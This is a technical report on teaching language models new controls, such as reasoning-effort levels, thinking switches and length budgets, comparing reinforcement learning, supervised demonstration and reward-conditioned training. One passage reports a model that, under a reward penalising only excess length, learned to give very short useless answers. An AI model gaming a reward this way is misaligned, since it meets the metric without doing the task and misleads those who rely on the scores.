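# Teaching Language Models New Controls: Reinforcement Learning Alone Compared with Supervised Demonstration

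## What a control interface is and how to tell that a model has learned it

A control interface is an input, set by a user or a developer, that is meant to change a language model's behaviour in some defined way. A familiar example sets how much a model reasons before it answers. For the gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, a developer writes "Reasoning: low" (or medium, or high) in the system prompt, the block of text that comes before the conversation. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model solves 50.4% of the problems on AIME 2025, a hard maths competition for school students, at low, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high. Its written reasoning also gets longer as the level goes up.

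The words "low" and "high" do not by themselves make a model reason briefly or at length. The weights are the same at every level, and only a few characters of input differ. Raschka points out in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that the line setting the effort level would not work on an arbitrary model, so at some stage the developer has to train the model to respond to it. The two main ways are to show the model examples of short reasoning under "low" and long reasoning under "high", or to let it write its own reasoning under each label and penalize length more heavily under "low". OpenAI has not published which it used, and Raschka suspects both. Anyone who wants to add a new control needs to know how well the second method works without the first, since somebody has to write the examples, or generate and filter them.

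### Prompts, policies and two kinds of training

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are chunks of text, often a word or part of one. The text it receives is the prompt. Given a prompt $x$, the model assigns a probability to every possible output $y$. This assignment is its policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The control signal is the part of $x$ that gives the chosen setting, such as "low" or 800. A model has learned the control if its policy changes in the right way when only that part changes.

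Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on demonstrations, which are prompts $x$ paired with desired outputs $y$, and makes those outputs more probable. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write the goal as minimising the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the demonstrations, and describe it as imitation of an expert. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates outputs from its own policy instead of being given them, a rule $r(x, y)$ scores each one, and training raises the average score.

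Jiang and colleagues show that SFT makes the same update as RL with an unusual reward, which is $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the demonstrated output and zero for every other output. If the model gives the demonstrated output a one-in-a-million chance, the reward for it is a million. This cancels the low probability, so the demonstration changes the weights however unlikely its text was beforehand. Ordinary RL doesn't compensate for low probability this way, so if the model never writes a short answer under "low", it never gets a reward for shortness.

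Most of the experiments on reasoning length use one form of RL, group-relative training (GRPO). It samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used it to teach a small maths model to follow the instruction "Think for N tokens", with one point for a correct answer and a deduction of 0.0003 for every token above or below N. Say N is 1,000 and the model writes four outputs:

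- correct, 1,000 tokens: 1.0
- correct, 2,000 tokens: 0.7
- wrong, 1,000 tokens: 0
- wrong, 3,000 tokens: −0.6

The average is 0.275, so the first two outputs become more likely and the last two less likely. The second output's probability increases even though it is twice the requested length. Training pushes the model towards following the requested length only because the first output's probability increases more.

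A warm start uses supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations of the control before reinforcement learning. For example, *BudgetThinker* (2025), which uses special control tokens to keep reasoning within a budget, fine-tunes the model on 41,000 problems with solutions and then trains it with GRPO.

### Three kinds of signal

How hard a control is to teach depends a good deal on what the signal means to the model before anyone trains it.

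At one extreme, the control is a new token with no prior meaning. *K2-V2* (2025) has low, medium and high effort, each with its own special token around the reasoning. A person can guess the effort level from the token's name, but the model receives a newly added special token as a single symbol, without its spelling, so it has to learn the token's meaning in training.

A number on a scale tells a pretrained model slightly more than an arbitrary token does, because the model has already seen that 900 is more than 300. *e1* (2025) puts a relative effort value in the prompt, and after RL both accuracy and the number of tokens rise overall with that value. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, takes lines such as "Thinking effort level: 0.8". Before a model is trained on such a control, it has no way to know what 0.8 is a fraction of. A model trained on 500 and 1,000 can also place 700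 between them, which it couldn't do with arbitrary tokens.

Some controls are sentences that the model can already partly understand. *ThinkDial* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) builds three effort modes out of written system prompts. The low-mode prompt begins "You have extremely limited time to think" and goes on to discourage reflection and verification. A model that has read a lot of human text and has been trained to follow instructions will tend to do what such a prompt asks even before it has trained on this control.

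An instruction may influence a model more than the model's output shows. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) studied how well models follow instructions about the form of their own reasoning, which they are known to do poorly. When the researchers began the reasoning with sentences that complied, models complied better in the rest of it if the prompt also contained the instruction. So the instruction was having some effect that the models' own openings often hid. Merely banning the most likely first token also raised average compliance.

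An example with invented numbers shows why this makes sentences easier. Suppose a model's reasoning averages 1,000 tokens. A sentence asking for brevity might reduce that to 700 without any training, while a new control token would leave it at 1,000. RL can still teach the model to respond to the new token, because output lengths vary and some outputs will be short enough, say 600 tokens, to earn a reward. The model just has more to learn. The difference matters much more for behaviour the model hardly ever produces unasked. If a sentence elicits the behaviour once in 20 tries and a new token once in 100,000, RL has something to reward with the sentence but almost nothing with the token. Success with written instructions therefore doesn't establish whether RL can also teach new tokens.

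Real interfaces tend to mix control values with ordinary language, which makes it harder to tell whether a model has learned the control or already understood the words. "Think for 1000 tokens" is an English sentence containing a number, and "low" is an ordinary word. The effort line in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) even includes the range of the scale and which end means more effort.

### What "reward alone" leaves out

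Teaching a control by "reward alone" usually means training without demonstrations of that control, although in almost every experiment the model has already seen demonstrations of other things. L1, for example, began as DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which had been trained with SFT to copy reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and then with RL to improve its maths. It could therefore already write long reasoning when Aggarwal and Welleck added their instruction to reason for N tokens. But it had not been shown examples of that request followed by N tokens of reasoning, so RL had to teach it to connect the two.

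Comparisons that claim to remove the demonstrations can still leave the model with other help. ThinkDial reports a version trained without its 6,000 examples of the three modes, but the SFT stage still included 12,000 ordinary reasoning traces. The control was also a written sentence, so the model had help from both the traces and the sentence's wording.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports a stricter case. It follows the recipe of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which skipped the customary SFT and went straight to RL (*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models*, 2025). The researchers used GRPO to train a base model, Qwen2.5 3B, on a number puzzle with a length budget in the prompt, so the reward had to teach both the task and the control. In the variant that rewarded responses close to the budget, they allowed a miss of 600 tokens at first and tightened this to 100 over 1,000 steps, so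 that the model could learn the puzzle before it had to follow the budget closely. Even this model did not start entirely without examples of length control, since its pretraining text presumably includes plenty of cases where someone asks for a short answer and gets one.

It is unclear whether some production models learned their controls through RL alone or also from supervised examples. Inkling learned its effort scale during RL with more than 30 million sampled outputs, after a fairly small SFT stage. According to Raschka, its developers do not disclose whether the SFT stage also contained effort labels, which would have given Inkling a warm start.

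### Four tests of learning

"The model learned the control" can mean several things, and one can be true without the others. The table compares five hypothetical models trained on requests for 500 and 2,000 tokens. Before this training, the model they all started from solved 40% of a problem set when it wrote about 500 tokens and 60% when it wrote about 2,000. All the figures in the table are invented.

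| Model | Length when asked for 500 | Length when asked for 2,000 | Accuracy at 500 | Accuracy at 2,000 | Length when asked for 1,000 (never trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 510 | 1,960 | 39% | 60% | 1,020 |
| B | 1,000 | 4,000 | 47% | 66% | 2,000 |
| C | 1,250 | 1,250 | 54% | 54% | 1,250 |
| D | 500 | 2,000 | 6% | 9% | 1,000 |
| E | 505 | 1,990 | 40% | 60% | 1,950 |

**Adherence** is how closely the output matches the request. Model A misses by 2% at both settings, while Model B consistently misses by 100%. Aggarwal and Welleck report a mean length error of about 3% for L1 on maths problems, but overshoots and undershoots cancel in a mean. A model that writes 500 tokens half the time and 1,500 the other half has a mean error of zero on a request for 1,000. L1's root-mean-square error, in which misses cannot cancel, is 18% on the same problems, so it matches the requested length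 less closely on individual answers than on average.

A label such as "low" does not specify a number of reasoning tokens. *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of biased answers, found that gpt-oss-120b reasoned for an average of 24 tokens at low effort and 86 at medium. OpenAI reports that the smaller gpt-oss model can use more than 20,000 tokens per problem on AIME. For this kind of control, one can therefore test only whether the settings differ.

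**Mode separation** is how distinct the behaviour is under different signals. The *BiasTrace* figures give a ratio of about 3.6 to 1. Model B separates its settings well, at 4 to 1, but fails on adherence. Model C has no separation, yet its average output of 1,250 tokens equals the average request, so an evaluation that pooled the two settings would find no error. Sometimes the separation is missing by design. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, notes that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash treat medium effort as high, so comparing those two settings on either model tests the same setting twice.

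Separation can be measured by the wording of outputs as well as their length. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) studied models with a switch that turns reasoning off, and measured both output length and the number of words, such as "wait", that signal continued reasoning. These measures showed a difference between two training recipes that accuracy did not. With reasoning off, the recipes scored 63.2% and 63.6% on one benchmark, but the first recipe's outputs averaged 1,086 tokens and contained 5,917 such words in total, while the second's averaged 586 tokens and contained 522.

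**Ability kept under each setting** measures how well the model still solves problems while following the control. Model D hits every length exactly but solves almost nothing, perhaps because it pads. Something similar happened to a real model in the *Thoughtology* experiment, where one reward only penalised going over the budget. The model learned to give very short responses that stayed within budget but were useless. L1 did much better, scoring about 1% below the same underlying model trained without length requests.

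A fair baseline for a model's score at a low-effort setting is what it could do at a similar output length before it learned the control. gpt-oss, for example, shouldn't be expected to score as well at low effort as at high. A higher score also doesn't prove that the control is working. In another comparison in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, the recipe that switched reasoning off more cleanly scored 60.6% with reasoning off, while the other scored 81.0% with outputs about twice as long. Much of that 20-point lead probably came from reasoning that the switch should have stopped. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found the same pattern during training. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43 while its outputs grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200.

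Scores can also mislead by falling even when the effort control works. On *Argo-Bench*, GPT-6 Astra's score rises from 33.3 at low effort to 51.8 at extra-high, but Qwen 3.8 Max's falls from 26.3 at medium to 24.4 at high. Qwen did reason more at high effort, but its context window is shorter than the other models', so longer reasoning fills it sooner. All 65 runs that ran out of context were Qwen's.

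**Behaviour at settings or tasks outside training** is the last test, and the one that shows whether the model learned a rule or a short list of cases. Model E handles requests for 500 and 2,000 very well, but it treats a request for 1,000 as a request for 2,000. L1's mean length error rose from 3% on maths to 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge questions, neither of which was in its RL training.

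An untrained setting can also have no effect. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on low, medium and high reasoning effort levels. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) set the effort to "none", and the model still began a reasoning trace every time. Other model families in the study that had an off switch for reasoning produced no unrequested reasoning in 9,751 outputs. Two rounds of further fine-tuning did not give gpt-oss a working off switch.

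## Teaching a control by demonstration

To teach a control by demonstration, a developer collects examples that each contain a question $q$, a control signal $c$ and an output $y$ of the kind the signal should produce. The question and the signal together form the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning then minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,c,y)} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, c, y_{<t})$$

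Here $y_t$ is the output's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. This is the ordinary SFT loss with the control signal $c$ in the context. It has no term for whether the output follows $c$, so the model learns to use $c$ only as far as it helps predict $y$.

### How a new token acquires meaning

A model converts each input token into a vector, its embedding, which later layers use to predict the output. A new token starts with an arbitrary embedding, so at first it gives those layers no useful information. Suppose the token should mean "low effort". With each short demonstration that follows the token, training adjusts the embedding slightly to make short outputs more likely. Training also changes the layers themselves, including the attention weights, which set how much each output position takes from the token. Over thousands of examples, the changes that favour short outputs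 add up, while those that favour a particular topic mostly cancel because the same topics also appear under the other settings.

The loss gives the model only a limited incentive to use the signal. Suppose half the outputs in a training set are long reasoning that always begins with "Okay", and half are direct answers that never do. Without the signal, the best prediction for the first token gives "Okay" a probability of one half, which adds $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) to the loss. With the signal, that part of the loss can fall to zero. After the first token, the signal is redundant because the output type is already clear from that token.

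Real outputs differ in less obvious ways, but the same limit applies. With two equally common settings, using the signal can lower the total loss on an output by at most 0.69 on average, however long the output is. Over 4,000 tokens of reasoning, that is less than 0.0002 per token. Training therefore pushes the model to use the signal mainly at the start of an output, with little pressure to keep using it afterwards.

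### Where the demonstrations come from

The oldest method is to label text that already exists. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model from scratch with a control code in front of each text. The codes mostly recorded where the text came from, such as Wikipedia or a product review site, and a review's code could include its star rating. These labels took almost no work to produce because websites had already sorted the text, but they cover only properties that somebody had recorded.

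In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labeled training text with automatic scorers. They put a "good" or "bad" token before each sentence or line of code, depending on whether its score for a property such as toxicity passed a threshold. They then pretrained small models on all the labeled text and put the "good" token in the prompt to generate text. The models could still learn grammar and facts from the bad sentences, but they produced far less undesirable text than ordinarily pretrained models.

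Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to fine-tuning in *SteerLM*, controlling several attributes at once. They trained one model on human ratings to score responses for qualities such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity. They then used it to label a larger set of conversations, and fine-tuned a second model on those conversations with the scores in the prompt. A user could then ask for a helpful answer with more or less humour. The same labelling also works on a model's own outputs.

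For a control on reasoning, there is rarely existing text to label, so developers generate the examples. One option is to take the two kinds of output from two different models. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 27,000 reasoning traces from an existing dataset as thinking examples, and 27,000 direct answers from the much larger Qwen3-235B with its reasoning switched off. It keeps a direct answer only if it is correct, stays within a length limit and contains no words such as "wait". Without that last filter, the training examples for direct answers would have included any reasoning that Qwen3-235B still wrote. *Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) pairs a long and a short answer to the same question, while ThinkDial shortens existing reasoning to make its lower-effort examples.

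Another option is to ask a capable model for the behaviour in plain words, then replace the request with the new signal. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) used this method to teach a model new words.

### Training nothing except a new word

Hewitt and colleagues froze every weight in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and trained only the embedding of one added word at a time, starting from a copy of the embedding of a neutral word such as "single". Ordinary SFT changes both the token's embedding and the weights that process it, so this method separates the two. For each new word, they had a stronger model answer 700 questions three times each under an instruction such as "Be as concise as possible", which produced 2,100 examples. They then replaced the instruction with "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the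 blank.

Seven words closed an average of 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the demonstrations. The word for single-sentence answers closed 98% of its gap, with Gemma's usual answers at 43 sentences and the demonstrations at about one. The word for long answers closed only 36%.

A new token can acquire a meaning without any change to the weights that process it, at least when the model can already produce the behaviour. Gemma could mostly do so already. The researchers questioned it about its new words and had another model turn the replies into instructions. Giving Gemma those instructions instead of the words closed 83% of the gap. Some of Gemma's descriptions made little sense to a person. For example, it offered "lack" as a synonym for the word for single-sentence answers, yet asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 43 sentences to 16.

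The 92% came from a loss that compares each demonstration with Gemma's default answer and raises the demonstration's probability relative to the default's. The plain SFT loss closed 70% of the gap. The two losses did about equally well on short answers (105% and 103%), but a word meaning "use 'like' as often as possible" reached 103% with the comparison and 30% without it. This is probably because most tokens in such a demonstration would be much the same in a normal answer, so the new word helps predict only a few of them, and the comparison emphasizes those few.

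The words' effect also depended on the sentence around them. For five of the words, the average was 101% with the exact training sentence, 75% across a set of wordings that included unfamiliar ones, and 52% when a prompt combined two new words. Training with 16 wordings, six of them negated, and about ten times as many steps raised the last two averages to 96% and 76%. A control demonstrated in only one position or phrasing is likely to have a similar weakness.

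### Qwen3's thinking and non-thinking modes

Qwen3 is the best-documented large model taught a control by demonstration. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team first trained the larger models to reason, with SFT and then RL. A further SFT stage, "thinking mode fusion", taught them to answer without reasoning when asked.

The fusion data contained thinking and non-thinking examples. For the thinking examples, the team sampled the reasoning model's answers to earlier training questions and filtered them, so that this stage would not damage the model's existing abilities. The non-thinking examples covered a range of tasks, including coding, maths, translation, creative writing and role-play. A flag in the user's message or the system prompt indicated the mode. Non-thinking outputs kept the markers that normally enclose the reasoning but left the space between them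 empty, so a developer can force non-thinking mode by inserting the empty block. Some thinking examples had no flag, to make thinking the default. In longer conversations, the team inserted several flags at random and had the output follow the latest one.

After this stage, Qwen3-32B scored 88.7 on the team's own test of mode switching, in which flags change during a conversation. Demonstrations had taught the model most of the skill but left a fair number of errors. A final round of RL, which rewarded obeying the flags along with more than 20 other tasks, raised the score to 98.9. The model's thinking-mode score on AIME 2024 fell slightly, from 83.8 to 81.9 after fusion and to 81.4 after the final RL. The team attributes this decline to training on a broader range of tasks.

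Fusion also gave the model an ability the team had not trained. If a developer cuts the reasoning off at a token limit and inserts a note that time is short, the model answers from the reasoning it has so far. The team attributes this to the model having learned both to reason in full and to answer without reasoning.

The smaller models, including Qwen3-8B, learned both modes by imitating larger Qwen3 models instead of going through these four stages. They first trained on the larger models' outputs, then learned to match a larger model's token probabilities on text the smaller models had generated. Most outside studies of Qwen3's switch use these smaller models, so their results don't directly test the fusion stage.

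### Reasoning that gets past the off switch

A model can leave its thinking block empty and then reason in the answer. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* measured this in Qwen3-8B. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems, switching reasoning off reduced the average output from 4,384 tokens to 958, and the count of words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" from 83,703 to 646. The switch clearly works, but Qwen3-8B still wrote more than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a thinking mode, which averaged 703 tokens on the same problems and used none of those words. The difference was larger on the harder AIME 2024 problems, where Qwen3-8B averaged 4,062 tokens with reasoning off and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 1,729.

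To find out what affects how well the two modes separate, the researchers taught both to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using SFT alone. All the training questions were maths. The thinking examples came from DeepSeek-R1 and the direct answers from NuminaMath, a collection of worked solutions. The researchers varied the amount of data, whether the two modes shared questions, the ratio between the modes, and the order of training. The table gives results on MATH500 with reasoning switched off. "Mixed" training shuffles both kinds of example, while "two-phase" training uses thinking examples first and then the mixture.

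| Training examples | Mixed: tokens | Mixed: accuracy | Two-phase: tokens | Two-phase: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2,214 | 60.1% | 871 | 47.3% |
| 40,000 | 1,438 | 62.1% | 799 | 43.5% |
| 80,000 | 1,086 | 63.2% | 640 | 51.9% |
| 140,000 | 776 | 63.9% | 586 | 63.6% |

More data made the off mode's outputs much shorter. With mixed training, their average length fell from 2,214 tokens to 776, not far above the 609 the model wrote before any of this training. On AIME 2024, it fell from 5,654 to 1,293, almost exactly the original length. The thinking mode also improved, from 18% to 36% on AIME 2024.

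On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, seven times as much data reduced the off-mode output only from 5,503 tokens to 4,583. Training had paired the off signal only with maths questions, and on other subjects the model mostly kept reasoning despite the signal.

More data didn't restore the original accuracy either. The model solved 75.0% of MATH500 before training and 63.9% in the off mode after training on 140,000 examples. The size of this loss is uncertain because another comparison in the same study puts the original model at 59.9%.

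**Sharing questions between the modes** made off-mode answers longer in the researchers' tests. It might be expected to help, because when the same question appears once with long reasoning and once with a direct answer, only the signal can explain the difference. But with 20,000 examples, off-mode answers on MATH500 averaged 2,214 tokens after training on paired questions and 1,598 after training on unpaired ones. With 40,000 examples, the averages were 1,438 and 943. Using unpaired questions lowered accuracy from 60.1% to 54.3% with the smaller set and barely changed it with the larger one.

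But an unpaired set of the same size also covers twice as many questions, which could account for most of the benefit. The 20,000 unpaired examples cover as many questions as 40,000 paired ones, and those two sets gave similar lengths: 1,598 and 1,438 tokens on MATH500, and 2,561 and 2,584 on AIME 2024. Someone with a limited supply of questions may therefore lose little by using each one twice. The researchers used paired examples in their final recipe because pairing gave them a larger dataset.

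**A larger share of direct answers** also shortened outputs in the off mode. With 80,000 examples in total, moving from equal shares to two direct answers per thinking example reduced the average length from 1,086 tokens to 761, about as short as with 140,000 examples in equal shares, and raised accuracy from 63.2% to 66.8%. Moving to four direct answers per thinking example brought no further reduction (789 tokens), and accuracy fell to 61.2%. As the thinking mode's share of the data shrank, its AIME 2024 score fell from 27.7% to 25.0% and then to 20.6%.

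Two-phase training gave the shortest off-mode outputs at every dataset size, but with fewer than 140,000 examples it greatly reduced accuracy. With 40,000 examples, the off mode scored 43.5%, nearly 19 points below mixed training. With 20,000 examples, two-phase training reduced the average output on GPQA from 5,503 tokens to 1,404, but accuracy fell from 39.5% to 26.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

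The study's original recipe used 80,000 mixed examples, and its final recipe used 140,000 in two phases. Of the 500-token drop between them, from 1,086 to 586, the additional data accounts for 310 tokens and the change of schedule for 190. The final recipe transferred poorly to MMLU-STEM, a broader set of science and maths questions. Its off mode scored nearly six points below the original model there, and its outputs were more than twice as long.

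### Why copying both modes does not separate them

A further experiment in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* shows that the stray reasoning comes from the thinking examples. The researchers trained one copy of the base Qwen2.5-7B model on direct answers only and another on a mixture of direct answers and thinking examples, with 80,000 examples each. On MATH500, the direct-only copy averaged 430 tokens and never wrote "wait" or similar words. The mixed copy, with reasoning switched off, averaged 2,971 tokens and used such words 64,622 times. It also solved 77.4% of the problems, against 53.1% for the direct-only copy. The direct-only copy's low score suggests that the terse NuminaMath solutions are part of the reason an off mode without stray reasoning scores badly.

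Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem. Its mixed copy kept off-mode responses fairly short, at 770 tokens, but its thinking mode was less accurate than that of a thinking-only copy, scoring 72.2% against 85.5% on MATH500 and 10.0% against 40.7% on AIME 2024.

The weak pressure to keep reading the signal explains part of this. Once an output has begun, its words are good evidence of the mode, and a model trained to predict text will use them. *Mid-Think* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this in Qwen3-8B. In thinking mode, the generated tokens attended most to the word "Okay" at the start of the reasoning. Adding "Okay" after the empty thinking block that switches reasoning off undid most of the block's effect. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 83.2% to 92.3%, close to the 94.6% of the full thinking mode, and the model wrote about 16 times as many words like "wait".

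The word has this effect because of the training data. Yang and colleagues also tested a model whose reasoning examples began with "We need", and in that model the attention moved to "We". Starting with "We" had no effect on Qwen3-8B, which stayed at 82.2%.

SFT has no good way to fix this, because it only trains the model to continue the demonstrations. Clean direct answers never contain "wait", so the model gets no practice at returning to a direct answer after writing it. Almost everything it has learned about what follows "wait" comes from long reasoning, so if it writes the word on a hard problem, it will probably keep reasoning, whatever the signal was. More demonstrations can make that first mistake rarer, which fits the shorter outputs at 140,000 examples, but they don't show the model how to recover from it.

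The two modes are also close together inside the network. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's average activations in the two modes were only 11 degrees apart at the layer they studied. Adding the difference to the activations of three models with reasoning off, without changing their weights, closed about 70% of the accuracy gap with the thinking mode on competition maths. Further training in the off mode can cause a similar shift. At equal accuracy, SFT moved the Qwen models more than twice as far towards the thinking mode as GRPO did.

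Wang and colleagues, from the group behind *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, concluded that better data would not be enough, so they changed the network. Each layer of a language model has an attention part and a feed-forward part. They gave the model two copies of every feed-forward part, one per mode, and used the control signal to select which copy runs for the whole output. Each training example therefore updates only the feed-forward copy for its own mode. They compared this design with an ordinary network trained on the same 54,000 examples using the earlier two-phase recipe. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024 with reasoning off, the new design reduced output from 8,665 tokens to 4,101 and words like "wait" from 6.0 per answer to 0.35. Accuracy rose from 35.3% to 44.7%, and the score in thinking mode stayed the same.

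Giving the two modes some separate weights did not reliably keep answers short with reasoning off. The modes still share attention weights, and versions built from models with stronger reasoning habits leaked more reasoning into the off mode. On GPQA with reasoning off, the modified Qwen2.5-7B wrote no words like "wait", but its answers averaged 3,857 tokens, compared with 2,910 for the ordinary network. They were also about five times as long as the model's answers before it learned the two modes.

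## Teaching a control by labelling the model's own outputs with their scores

SteerLM labelled conversations that already existed. A developer with nothing suitable to label can instead have the model write the outputs, score them, and use the scores as labels. This is reward-conditioned training, and one round of it goes like this:

1. The model writes several outputs for each prompt.
2. A scorer gives each output a score. The scorer can be a program that checks the answer, a reward model (a network that predicts human ratings) or a person.
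3. The developer adds the score to the prompt, for example as "Score: 0.7".
4. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the labelled outputs, usually including the bad ones.
5. From then on, a user who wants a good output asks for a high score.

The four outputs in the L1 example scored 1.0, 0.7, 0 and −0.6. GRPO makes the last two less likely, while reward-conditioned training makes all four more likely, each when the model is asked for that output's score. A model that learned this perfectly would answer correctly at the right length when asked for 1.0, and would write a wrong answer three times too long when asked for −0.6.

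This method combines elements of the two that this report compares. As in RL, the model produces the outputs and a reward scores them, so nobody has to write demonstrations. But the reward affects only the prompt. The loss is the ordinary SFT loss, which treats good and bad outputs the same way.

With unlimited data, Bayes' rule gives what the model learns, as Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) show in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* In the notation used here,

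$$\pi(y \mid x, r) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(r \mid x, y)}{P(r \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy that wrote the outputs and $r$ is the score. If a tenth of all outputs to a prompt get the top score, then under the top label an output that always gets it becomes ten times as likely as before, and an output that never gets it disappears.

### Relabelling

The label can record any measurable property. Suppose the prompt asks for 500 tokens of reasoning and the model writes 2,000. L1's reward would deduct 0.45 points. With relabelling, the developer instead changes the request in the stored copy to 2,000 tokens, which makes the output a correct example of following that request. Every output can be used for training this way, whatever its length.

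The label records only length, though. If the 2,000-token output also has a wrong answer, the model learns to give wrong answers at that length. The developer has to add a second label for correctness or discard the outputs with wrong answers.

Relabelling is older than language models. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to work by Kaelbling in 1993. A well-known later version, hindsight experience replay, trains an agent to reach goals by storing each attempt as if its end point had been the goal.

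### From game controls to reward tokens

Schmidhuber (2019) proposed in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* to make reward an input. His system would take a command such as "get so much reward within so much time" and output an action, whereas many RL systems learn to predict how much reward an action will bring. Any stretch of past behaviour is an example of obeying a command to get the reward it earned in the time it took, so one trial of 1,000 steps yields about half a million training examples.

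Srivastava and colleagues turned this into an algorithm for small control tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft. The agent starts with random actions, then alternates between training on its best attempts so far and making new ones. Each new attempt is given a request at or slightly above the average score of the very best attempts. During an attempt, the algorithm subtracts each reward from the request, so the agent's input always includes how much it still has to earn. Results against standard RL were mixed. The algorithm matched one method and trailed another on the lander, beat both on a shooting game, and was much slower on a double-pendulum balancing task.

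Requesting a reward worked as a control. For one trained lander, the correlation between the reward requested and the reward obtained was about 0.98, although most of its later training used attempts with rewards near the maximum. Some other agents didn't produce very low rewards when asked to.

When Srivastava and colleagues placed the request alongside the network's other inputs, results were very inconsistent. They needed a design in which the request multiplies other signals inside the network, so that the network can't easily ignore it. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) developed a similar method in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* and also found that multiplication helped substantially. Both findings are consistent with the SFT loss putting only weak pressure on a network to use a control signal.

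Kumar and colleagues describe a mediocre attempt as optimal supervision for a mediocre policy. They derive the method from a standard RL objective of raising the average reward without moving too far from the policy that collected the data. The model learns to reproduce the attempts that earned each score $Z$, and the developer then requests each score with a frequency proportional to its frequency in the data times $e^{Z/\beta}$, where a smaller $\beta$ shifts the requests further toward high scores. The improvement comes from requesting high scores more often than they occurred, since the supervised step doesn't improve the policy by itself. In their experiments, some variants worked well, but a significant gap to the best RL methods remained.

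Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the idea with the kind of network that language models use. They trained it on other agents' recorded behaviour, represented as a sequence of states, actions and "returns-to-go" (the reward still to come). On a set of simulated robot tasks where 100 is expert level, it averaged 74.7, against 63.9 for a strong RL method and 46.4 for plain imitation of all the data. It was less consistent on Atari games, where 100 is a professional player's score, beating the RL method on Breakout (267.5 to 211.1) but losing badly on Qbert (15.4 to 104.2).

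*RvS* (2021) generalised the label by treating rewards and goals in one framework, as two kinds of outcome to condition on. The design is still in use. *Decision Titan* (2026) adds a long-term memory to it. *DT-JEPA* (2026), which trains models to predict future representations, interprets the earlier work as suggesting that the choice of label is central to how well such models generalise.

Discarding the bad attempts can work as well as labelling them for someone who only ever wants the best behaviour and knows how much data to keep, but it gives the user no control to adjust. Chen and colleagues tested this kind of filtering by imitating only the top 10% of the data. On three medium-quality robot datasets, it scored 42.9, 65.9 and 78.8, while Decision Transformer, which uses the labels, scored 42.6, 67.6 and 74.0.

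Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) brought the method to language models in *Quark*. They had GPT-2 continue prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity detector, and sorted them by score into five equal groups, each with its own new token. They then trained the model on all five groups with the matching token in the prompt, and penalized it for drifting from the original GPT-2. The model wrote new continuations using the token for the least toxic group, and the cycle repeated. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52% to 3.5%. PPO, a standard RL method, reached 4.4%.

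Quark's tokens start without any meaning and acquire one from scores alone, with no human-written example of obeying them. That makes it close to a direct test of teaching a new control token from reward information. The authors also varied how the model sampled and what it trained on:

| Sampling new text with | Training on | Toxicity (average of the worst in 25) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
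| the top token | all groups | 0.194 | 12.7 |
| a random token | all groups | 0.286 | 12.4 |
| the original model | all groups | 0.291 | 12.5 |
| the top token | the best group only | 0.115 | 21.9 |
| no tokens | the best group only | 0.263 | 14.2 |

Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is according to a larger model, so lower perplexity usually means more fluent text. Training on only the best group gave the least toxic text, but it was less fluent and much more repetitive. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfit to a small set of good examples. The bad examples seem to have helped the model keep writing normally.

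Quark's tokens stand for ranks in the pool, so the level each one represents changes as the pool improves. Toxicity fell under all five tokens during training, though their order stayed the same. This is a drawback for a control interface, because a user who needs a fixed level would do better with the score itself.

In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) labelled each existing response with the scores themselves, one for each quality, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on the results. Few responses scored high on both qualities, so they prompted the model for high scores on both, scored the 20,000 outputs, and trained again on the better ones, labelled with the scores they had actually received. The resulting model gave better trade-offs than RL on the two text tasks they tried.

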